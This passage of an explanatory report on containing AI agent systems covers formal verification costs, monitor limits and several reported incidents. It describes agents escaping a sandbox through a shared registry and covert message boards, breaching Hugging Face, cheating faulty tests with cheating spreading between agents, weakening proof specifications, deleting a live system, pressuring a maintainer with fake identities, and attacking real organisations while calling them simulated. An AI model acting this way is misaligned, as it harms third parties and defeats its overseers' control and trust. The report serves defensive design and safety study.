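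Giving each agent its own credential would have made the activity easier to trace, but probably wouldn't have stopped the messages. The second message board appeared after OpenAI removed the shared credential. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could write to it with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that the registry wasn't designed to isolate its users from one another. Before the agents began to communicate deliberately, they could already see which packages others had fetched. The toy machine's shared file counter revealed the same sort of information.

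A separate registry for each run, filled in advance and disconnected from the internet, would have closed both routes. However, a run that needed an unexpected package would then fail, and many of these agents started looking for a way out because their tasks were blocked.

OpenAI's later repairs went in this direction. It removed the registry from the research environment, at first blocked all outgoing traffic, and required a microVM for every run. Its new design has two independent layers of network control and bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June. Hugging Face's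 *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists new credentials, stricter controls on what may run on its clusters, and alerts that reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Like the registry, the model provider that all three agents in the invoice pipeline share could let them pass messages to each other. If the provider stored each agent's conversations where the company's other agents could retrieve them, the reader and the payer could leave messages for each other there. The company should therefore treat the provider's storage and access rules as part of the boundary between its agents.

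### An ordinary failure or a change in attackers

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was a classic failure of segregation. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually get through and plan to limit the damage. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not do this, and that almost everything its report presents as an ability of the models also depended on their environment.

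OpenAI accepts that its controls needed strengthening, and it calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It also argues that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that the attackers' limited attention will slow it down. Agents can try many routes at once, share what they find, and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

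Horatau's reading explains the escape better, because the messages required no special skill, responders had identified the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and known methods of separation would have blocked the route. OpenAI itself says that least privilege and segregation are as important as ever.

But poor segregation explains only part of what followed. The agents got through the rebuilt registry within two days, although OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that Artifactory's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The agents also broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's sandbox design can't explain that breach. A company might once have accepted the risk of undiscovered flaws in a large shared service because few attackers had the time to look for them, but that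 risk is now much greater.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a middle position in a discussion summarised by SANS, a security training organisation. He accepts that AI is changing what is possible in cyberattacks, but calls this incident a failure of testing and containment and says the model did what it was told. That last claim is doubtful, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Those agents were therefore misaligned in the sense used here.

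Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This seems right for controls that filter a connection and depend on having no flaws, but it is less clear for controls that remove the connection.

### Cheating that spreads through permitted messages

Closing the registry would have stopped messages that OpenAI never meant to allow. But many systems need agents to read one another's work, so bad conduct could spread over connections that the designer wants to keep. The incident is weak evidence about whether it spreads this way because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

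Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

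Every agent worked in a private copy of the task. In the team experiments, it could also open a shared record of its teammates' submissions, most of them marked accepted or rejected. The record was the only connection between agents in many of the experiments, and it was one that the system's instructions openly described. These results, from several of the experiments, are all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

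| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a cheat marked accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of record, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. The rejection label matters, since far fewer agents copied a rejected cheat than an accepted one, but the next agent can still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test.

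Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but were not given the sentence.

To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the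 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat in the record was unlabeled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

The results also differed greatly between models. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model tested, so the experiments give little evidence about why it behaved differently. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often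 cheating would start or spread in ordinary office work.

At least one similar case has occurred in a working research system. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept false proofs. The system added every accepted proof to the library, and agents looking there for good techniques found the false proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

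A separation kernel would not have prevented any of this, because the agents were supposed to read the record and the library. Information-flow labels could mark a teammate's work as untrusted, but an agent that builds on that work must still read it. Vaid recommends improving the acceptance check, for example with hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive before acceptance.

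Suppose the invoice company runs twenty readers that use a shared file of accepted records as examples. If one reader invents an account number for an incomplete invoice and the scaffold accepts the record because every field is full, the other readers may learn from it to invent numbers too. The scaffold should compare the number with the supplier register before accepting the record. It could also send rejected records to the clerk and keep them out of the shared file, though Vaid did not test whether hiding rejected work stops such behavior from spreading.

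Starting a new session for each invoice may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents in Vaid's experiments cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

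## What verification costs and how much of an agent system it reaches

Where a proof would help, someone has to write it and keep it up to date. For the seL4 kernel, this took experts many times longer than writing the kernel itself. In 2026, coding agents greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, but people still have to decide what to prove, and most of a typical agent system has no proof.

### The effort behind seL4 and Nitro

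The most careful account of seL4's cost comes from Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code matches the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled binary | 2 |
| Describing system configurations and linking the descriptions to the proofs | 2 |
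| Verifying a faster route for common messages | 0.4 |

The total is about 31 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives an older round figure of 25, but a post on the seL4 mailing list recommends the 2014 numbers. Nine of the 20.5 person-years went into reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that repeating the work for a new kernel would take 8 person-years, including writing the kernel.

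The security proofs took much less work than the correctness proof because they build on it. Klein and colleagues think that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

The seL4 kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, and repeating the work would cost an estimated $127 per line. By an industry rule of thumb, certification to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, costs $1,000 per line and requires weaker evidence than seL4's proof. According to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), seL4 cost only two to three times as much as a similar kernel without proofs. These comparisons come from seL4's own developers and concern a small kernel designed for verification.

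The proof about the C code also revealed 144 defects in the kernel. Other people had already found 16 by using the kernel before the developers began that proof in earnest.

seL4's proofs had 200,000 lines in 2009 and now have well over a million, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, Becker, Chong and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, though the proofs are not yet complete.

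### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof about one version of a program does not apply to the next, so seL4's developers rerun all the proofs after every change to the main version of the kernel. Heiser explains that they accept a change that breaks a proof only once someone has repaired the proof.

The effort needed to verify a change depends less on its size than on how many other parts of the kernel it affects. Klein and colleagues describe small optimisations that took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. Adding a single-use capability for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but the developers needed about a person-year to repair the proofs because the new capability broke facts that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

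Proofs can also delay improvements. In 2014, the fastest unverified version of seL4 delivered a short message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but expected smaller and smaller gains from the effort.

This much verification work is practical for a kernel because a kernel's job changes slowly. A scaffold or tool may change every week, so if verifying it took as much work as verifying seL4, its developers would probably abandon the proof or stop improving the program. However, developers of verified code spend almost no time fixing implementation bugs.

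### Scaling the figures up to Linux

Applying seL4's ratio of proof to code to Linux's 20 million lines gives a rough idea of what a proof of Linux would involve:

```
seL4 in 2009:  200,000 / 10,000 = 20 lines of proof per line of code
seL4 now:      over 1,000,000 / 10,000 = over 100
Linux:         20,000,000 × 20 = 400 million lines of proof
               20,000,000 × 100 = 2 billion lines of proof
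```

The part of the correctness proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. At the same rate, Linux would take 22,000.

These numbers are only illustrative because the ratio is not fixed. seL4's ratio rose fivefold, largely because its developers proved more properties and covered more processors. Linux might need a much higher ratio, since nobody designed it for verification. In the larger stage of seL4's correctness proof, 80% of the effort went into invariants, facts that must remain true after every kernel operation. A new feature usually adds invariants that all the other operations must preserve, so the effort can grow faster than the code. But the estimate could also be too high, because any one machine uses only part of Linux and a figure in person-years assumes that people write the proofs.

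Shrinking the part that needs a proof is more practical. Heiser's group studied known Linux compromises rated "critical", the most severe category, and found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% to below critical. A file system flaw that can give an attacker control of the whole machine in Linux would give control of only the file system's own sandbox in a microkernel system.

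This benefit comes from the design, so an unverified microkernel would provide it too. Heiser's group develops seL4 and has a stake in the result. The study covers only attacks on an operating system, so we can't use it to estimate how many agents would escape through a package registry or a leaked credential.

Switching to a microkernel also means writing or adapting the drivers, file systems and network software that Linux includes. A company can avoid much of this work by running Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. Heiser points out that the program that emulates hardware for the virtual machine needs no proof. Each virtual machine has its own isolated copy, so a flaw in one copy doesn't expose the others.

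### Proofs written by language models

Until recently, language models were poor at proofs about systems code. In an earlier study, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that a model small enough to run on a company's own machines had proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. A month later, He, Li and colleagues reported 77.6% on another set in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. Their system paired a small model with a search program that repaired failed steps and dropped any approach for which it found a counterexample. Experts who worked with the system spent 71% less effort on writing proofs, on average.

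The sets of theorems differ, so these percentages are not strictly comparable. In each case, people had already written the statements to prove.

General coding agents then did better than the specialised systems. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 the theorems of Iris, a library for proving facts about concurrent programs that share memory. The agent had up to 30 attempts at each theorem, and a proof checker returned the error after each failure. It proved all 4,257 theorems in Iris's core and 217 more about Rust's standard libraries. People had published proofs of the Iris theorems long before, so the model may have seen them in training. The agent also proved 72 other theorems, for which this is less of a worry because nobody had yet carried them over to the Lean version of Iris.

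The most important result for isolation is the verification of a whole kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used coding agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system written for teaching, in 102 days, spending less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions. Even if both researchers had worked every day, their effort would total less than 0.6 person-years, compared with 20.5 for seL4's correctness proof.

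xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and its proofs have about 1.6 million. They cover the boot code and several processor cores running at once, which seL4's proofs do not. The main theorem also allows for an untrusted program in a sandbox. Such a program may print anything, but it can't change a file unless it inherited access to that file from the program that started it. However, the proofs don't include noninterference, so one program might still learn another's secrets.

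Maintaining the proofs also took less work. They describe the compiled kernel byte by byte, so even a small change to the source code broke many of them. An agent repaired them within several hours each time. Most of these changes were probably simpler than the hardest changes to seL4, because the researchers changed little in xv6 apart from fixing bugs.

Sources disagree somewhat about price. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) describes model calls as prohibitively expensive and counts about 70,000 separate goals in seL4's verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid for subscriptions instead of individual calls, which may explain part of the difference. Even at a dollar per goal, the total would be $70,000, about the cost of half a person-year in the seL4 project. That seems affordable for a kernel that many companies would share.

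### Specifications and hardware models

A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the theorem isn't worth proving. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the parts were finished. The agent replied that one wasn't, because the theorem about recovering files after a crash was vacuous. The theorem assumed that after every restart the disk held a fresh copy of the original files, instead of whatever was there when the power failed. The checker had accepted its proof. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

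Early in the project, agents also changed a function's specification when this made the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting specifications in separate files, to make clear which files an agent should leave alone. The same precaution matters if the agent writing the proofs might be misaligned. Such an agent can't get an invalid proof past a sound checker, but it could weaken the theorem without anyone noticing.

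People therefore have to read the theorem and everything that gives it meaning. For xv6's main theorem, this means about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines describing the processor, which is far less than 1.6 million but still a lot to check by eye. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to F\*, a programming language built for proofs, gives the same warning. The language's developers had agents write a verified memory manager and a verified version of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections, each over 100,000 lines long. They still had to make sure that the proofs established what they intended.

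Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing specifications was the slowest part of the work. They usually learned that a specification was too weak only when a later proof failed, and each round of corrections took about an hour. It helped to have several agents review a design before anyone attempted the proofs, because the reviewers found many problems at once.

The company's payment monitor would raise similar questions on a smaller scale. Its specification might require that the payments made with one right never exceed the ceiling. Suppose the monitor deducts an amount and instructs the bank, but the connection drops before the bank replies. If the monitor sends the instruction again, the bank may pay twice even though the monitor deducted the amount only once. A theorem that assumed the bank receives every instruction exactly once would be true but would not cover this case. An agent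 could write the proof quickly, but somebody who understands banking would have to notice the assumption.

Verification also still requires an accurate model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of RISC-V processors and found an error in it that let one core restore access to a page of memory just after another core had removed it. They also found that xv6's boot code left out a setting that the RISC-V standard requires. Nobody had noticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator that turned the setting on by default. Tests against real boards can reveal where a model or emulator differs from the hardware, but they can't rule out further differences.

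### What researchers have verified in each layer

Devices make the problem harder because their behaviour is often poorly documented. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a talk by an engineer at Galois, which had to reconstruct a model of an Ethernet device from a datasheet when it verified the device's driver. In another talk, a researcher at UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and describes deriving the model from the device's circuit design instead. This would be much harder for an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs language models, because accelerators are far more complex and outsiders rarely have their designs.

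The table gives the main published results for each layer of an agent system:

| Layer | What researchers have verified | What ordinary systems rely on without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Timing isolation in MIT's prototype processor | Commercial processors |
| Accelerator drivers | Only much simpler drivers, such as the one for Ethernet | The drivers for graphics processors and other AI chips |
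| Hypervisor | seL4 on certain processors; the core operations of Amazon's engine | Most other hypervisors; device handling in Amazon's engine |
| Guest system | xv6, without noninterference | Linux and Windows |
| Container runtime | No widely used one | The container software and the kernel that containers share |
| Network proxy | Possible building blocks, such as TLS 1.3 | The proxy's own code and its list of destinations |
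| Scaffold | LLMbda's interpreter | The scaffolds of mainstream agents |
| Tools | Small programs, such as xv6's `echo` and `grep` | Browsers, PDF readers and most other tools |
| Model | No comparable proof of behaviour | The model's output |

A gap in this table matters only if the layer is part of the trusted computing base for the property being guaranteed. For example, if the two agents run in separate virtual machines, the company doesn't need to prove anything about the reader's guest system, scaffold, tools or model to stop the reader from copying the bank credential out of the payer's memory.

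Whether the company pays only what it owes depends on almost every layer, and separate proofs of the layers would not be enough to guarantee it. In her summit talk, Anjana Rajan, a former White House adviser on formal methods, warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

### Why the model has no comparable specification

seL4's specification is useful because it is shorter and simpler than the code. He and colleagues put its simplest version at 3,000 lines, against about 10,000 lines of C. It describes what each operation should do without repeating how the code does it.

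Nobody can write a similar description of a language model. For the model that reads invoices, the description might require that it always record the account number the supplier meant to give and never treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction. A proof would need mathematical definitions of what a supplier meant and of what counts as treating a sentence as an instruction, and these would have to cover every text that a stranger might send.

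The model's calculation is easy to specify. Its weights, the numbers set by training, determine how likely each possible next word is. A programmer could prove that the software performs this calculation correctly, which would rule out some bugs. But the weights are the only complete description of the model's behaviour, so the proof would show only that the model does what its weights make it do. The proof would hold even if training had given the model an aim that nobody intended.

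Some narrower requirements are easy to state, such as that a record must contain a date and an eight-digit account number. The scaffold can check each output against these requirements, so nobody needs to prove anything about the model. The payment monitor works the same way.

### A small verified core or several unverified controls

In *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012) argue for a small verified core. The designer arranges the system so that only a few components can violate the property that matters, then proves those components correct and relies on the kernel to restrict the others. In their case study, a network access controller, two components each contain a complete copy of Linux, and the security proof does not depend on what the untrusted components do. The proof covered only a model of the system, and by 2012 they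 had built only an initial framework for extending it to the code.

Heiser also criticizes adding protection to a large system after it is built. For example, he considers SELinux, which adds stricter access rules to Linux, unsuitable for critical uses because the rules depend on the same huge, unverified kernel.

The alternative is to put several controls around an agent and accept that each may have flaws. For example, a company might run gVisor inside a virtual machine and filter the network traffic separately. These controls work on ordinary servers today, and nobody has to specify them formally. Martin Dehnel-Wild, whose company Kry10 builds products on seL4, makes a related argument in the summit abstracts. He treats security as a matter of making attacks too expensive, and thinks wider use of formal tools will achieve more than stronger proofs.

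Layering works best when the controls fail independently:

```
chance that both fail =
    chance that the first fails
    × chance that the second fails, given that the first has failed
```

If each control has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if an attacker who can break the first control can break the second 80% of the time, both fail 8% of the time, and the second control adds little. Capable agents probably raise both the 10% and the 80%, since they can keep looking for flaws for as long as someone pays for the computing time. In August, Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine.

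A theorem about a boundary holds however capable attackers become, provided its assumptions are true. This is the best argument for a verified core, and it has grown stronger as models have become better at finding flaws. The objection about cost has also weakened since the xv6 project. However, a proof can't make up for a connection that shouldn't exist, such as the agents' connection to the package registry in the Hugging Face incident. A second control of a different kind can help if one of the proof's assumptions is false, for example because of a flaw in the processor.

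It probably makes sense for most companies to remove unnecessary connections first, since this is cheap and works with or without a proof. A verified hypervisor is then worth having wherever components with different secrets share a machine. The few short programs that make final decisions, such as the payment monitor, are good candidates for new proofs. At seL4's rates, verifying a 1,000-line monitor would cost between $127,000 and $362,000, and agents could now do much of that work for less. The rest of the system, including the guest systems, the scaffold and most of the tools, will have to rely on unverified controls for some time.

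Regulation may encourage more companies to use verified software. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will come with a technical standard for operating systems. Early drafts didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to provide weaker evidence, such as the results of a tool that searches code for memory errors. According to the summit abstracts, the drafters have since accepted June Andronick's proposals to include proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard is unfinished.

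## Harm done with authority the agent was given

Even if every layer below the model had a proof, the payer could still use a valid right to pay Calder Print for goods that never arrived. The payment would break no boundary, because the company gave the payer that right so that it could make payments. The argument that isolation alone cannot rule out such harm has three premises:

- Isolation determines which actions an agent can take.
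- A useful agent needs some actions that have consequences.
- Whether such an action does harm can depend on facts that the isolating layer doesn't have.

If these are all true, any isolation that lets the agent do its job will also let it do some harm. That harm may still be small, since a £40,000 ceiling limits the loss to £40,000 whatever the payer does.

The premise about isolation is close to a definition, but the one about useful agents is a claim about what companies want, and the trend supports it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its developers now routinely grant that access because it makes them more productive. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps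 growing as agents get more access.

### What a monitor can enforce

The premise about missing facts needs a more exact statement. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it before it breaks a rule. He found that such a policy must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
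- Nothing that happens later in a run can make up for a violation.
- Every violation occurs at some definite point in the run.

Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property. "Never use the network after reading the ledger" is an example. Noninterference is not a safety property, because checking it requires comparing runs, but a monitor can guarantee it by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs. "Every payment eventually appears in the ledger" is not one either, because a missing entry could still appear later. A designer could replace it with a rule that a monitor can enforce, such as "no new payment until the last one is in the ledger".

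"The company pays only what it owes" meets all three conditions, because each wrong payment is a violation at the moment it leaves. A kernel still can't enforce it, since it has no record of what the company owes. Let `view(r)` be the part of a run `r` that the monitor can observe. The monitor's decision can depend only on that part:

```
if view(r1) = view(r2), then decision(r1) = decision(r2)
```

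If `r1` is harmless and `r2` is harmful, the monitor has to allow both or block both.

Suppose the payer still holds the full bank credential, as in the company's original design. In one run it correctly pays £40,000 to Calder Print, and in another it pays the same amount to a rival printer by mistake. The kernel handles these system calls:

| System call | Payment to Calder Print | Payment to the rival |
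|---|---|---|
| Connect | To the bank | To the bank |
| Send | 412 encrypted bytes | 412 encrypted bytes |
| Receive | 96 encrypted bytes | 96 encrypted bytes |

The two account numbers are encrypted and have the same length, so no system-call rule can allow one payment and block the other.

A program closer to the payment has more information, and can therefore enforce more. But at each level, some harmful payments still look the same as harmless ones:

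| Who checks | Information available | Can distinguish | Cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Which program sends how much data over which connection | The bank and a stranger's server | Payments to Calder Print and to the rival |
| Payment tool that checks the supplier register | Account number and amount | Registered and unregistered accounts | Payments to two registered suppliers |
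| Payment monitor with a right for one invoice | The approved supplier and ceiling as well | Calder Print and the rival | Payments for goods that arrived and for goods that didn't |
| Clerk with a delivery note | The note as well | Deliveries with and without a note | A true note and a forged one |

### An agent that deleted a live system

An action that is right in one place can be harmful in another. Docker, which makes container software, describes how Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, set out to fix a small bug in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Kiro was running with an engineer's permissions, and it deleted the production environment, which customers were using, in order to rebuild it.

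Kiro used permissions it had been given, without escaping from anything or stealing a credential. Docker says that deleting and recreating an environment is a legitimate repair in many settings. In a test environment, the same commands would probably have done no harm. Docker also argues that a senior engineer with the same permissions would have asked a colleague first. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has an interest in such stories. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI. The two explanations are compatible, since the permissions were too broad and the agent used them badly.

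### Narrower rights and actions that can be undone

Amazon's explanation suggests an objection to the argument, which is that the designer can narrow the agent's rights. When the company limited the payer to Calder Print's invoice, the payer could not pay the rival. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a gym reservation agent that had permission to call a particular part of a booking service, with no restriction on whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a requester, an operation, a resource and a condition, and allowing rights only to shrink when one agent delegates to another.

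Narrowing a right sometimes has almost no downside. OpenAI found a case in training where an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent's browser happened to have full administrator rights, which the agent used to change the time. The browser didn't need those rights, and training then rewarded the agent for using them.

More often, narrowing a right takes work, because somebody has to decide what a job requires before the agent starts. Kiro could have had permission to edit one program but not to delete its environment. If the bug did require a rebuild, an engineer would have had to step in. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can also edit it badly, so Kiro could still have broken Cost Explorer, though perhaps in a way that was easier to repair.

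Another objection is that an agent's actions don't need to have lasting consequences. The payment monitor could hold each payment until the evening so the clerk could cancel it. A cloud service could keep a deleted environment for a week. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends placing very few restrictions on routine, reversible actions and requiring explicit authorisation for actions that destroy something or affect another system.

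A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the clerk never looks at the queue, the company pays the wrong supplier a few hours later. The agent also mustn't be able to empty the queue or delete the backup. Some harm can't be reversed. Once the rival's price is on Calder Print's bank statement, the company can't take it back. Delays also hold up any work that depends on the action. An agent that books a flight can't wait until evening to find out whether it has a seat.

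### Typed outputs and independent approval

A designer can also give the monitor more of the relevant facts by requiring typed outputs, which have a fixed set of fields whose values a program can check. If the payer has to include an order number with each payment, the monitor can look up the order and refuse a payment whose supplier or amount doesn't match. The monitor can then distinguish the two payments that looked identical to the kernel, and it can enforce the rule "never pay more than the order amount".

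The monitor can compare the fields with the company's records, but it can't check whether the records are true. If someone has wrongly marked an order as delivered, the payment will still pass the check. Typed outputs also suit some kinds of work much better than others. A coding agent's output is a program, and a scaffold can easily check that it is valid code. But the scaffold can't always determine what the code will do, because mathematicians proved in the 1950s that no general method can answer such questions for every program. As with the receipts discussed earlier, a fixed form also gives the agent no room to explain an unusual case when it should.

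The remaining option is approval by someone who knows more than the monitor and whom the agent doesn't control. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case in which this worked. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Bruce Schneier, 2026) quotes its account. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters turned off, took the other two.

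In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several online identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer, a human, noticed the problem and refused.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so even a perfect sandbox would have allowed the connection. The agent only proposed code to an open-source project, which anyone may do, and someone else had to accept the proposal. But the fake identities show that an agent may try to influence the person who approves its actions.

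Approval takes time. A clerk who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 payments a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes approving them. A coding agent may take thousands of actions, which makes approval fatigue even more likely. Docker also warns that thousands of actions can each look plausible while the agent as a whole has drifted from its task, and an approver who considers actions one at a time would miss this.

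Having a second model approve actions is cheaper, but it can't replace isolation either. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automatic check reviews actions before they run. Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on this mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the check allowed a harmful program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network traffic and keeping credentials away from them, and Willison agrees.

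### The four incidents at Anthropic

AISI meant its agents to have internet access, but in four other incidents the models had access that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September, after finding transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

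The same outside partner had built all the tests. In each, a model had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. Seven runs were involved, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | How it judged its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository, and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation and explained away evidence that it was real |
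| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts at unrelated organisations | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in the same depth |

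PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed it and one of them had leaked the credential.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly said they were in a simulation. Anthropic later decided it had relied too much on what the models said. Its September assessment identifies two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

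The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model stated this from about 11% to 88%. With or without those signs, it kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays. When Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

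Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no aim beyond the assigned task. The models were still misaligned in the sense used here, because they used means their operator hadn't intended.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. A correctly configured ordinary firewall would probably have been enough. Even a verified kernel would have enforced the faulty configuration as written. A simple check before each run could have caught the mistake by trying to contact an outside server and cancelling the test if the attempt succeeded.

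None of the prompts specified which machines the model was allowed to attack, a further weakness that capabilities would have addressed. If each model had received a capability to its target machine and no other network access, it could not have reached a real company with a similar name, whether or not it treated the task as a simulation. Information-flow labels would have helped less, because the model itself chose whom to attack.

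Anthropic later tested whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeated the claim that its surroundings were simulated so persistently that the monitor treated it as true. An independent approver therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a record of which servers it contacted.

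### Fewer attempts through prompts and scaffolds

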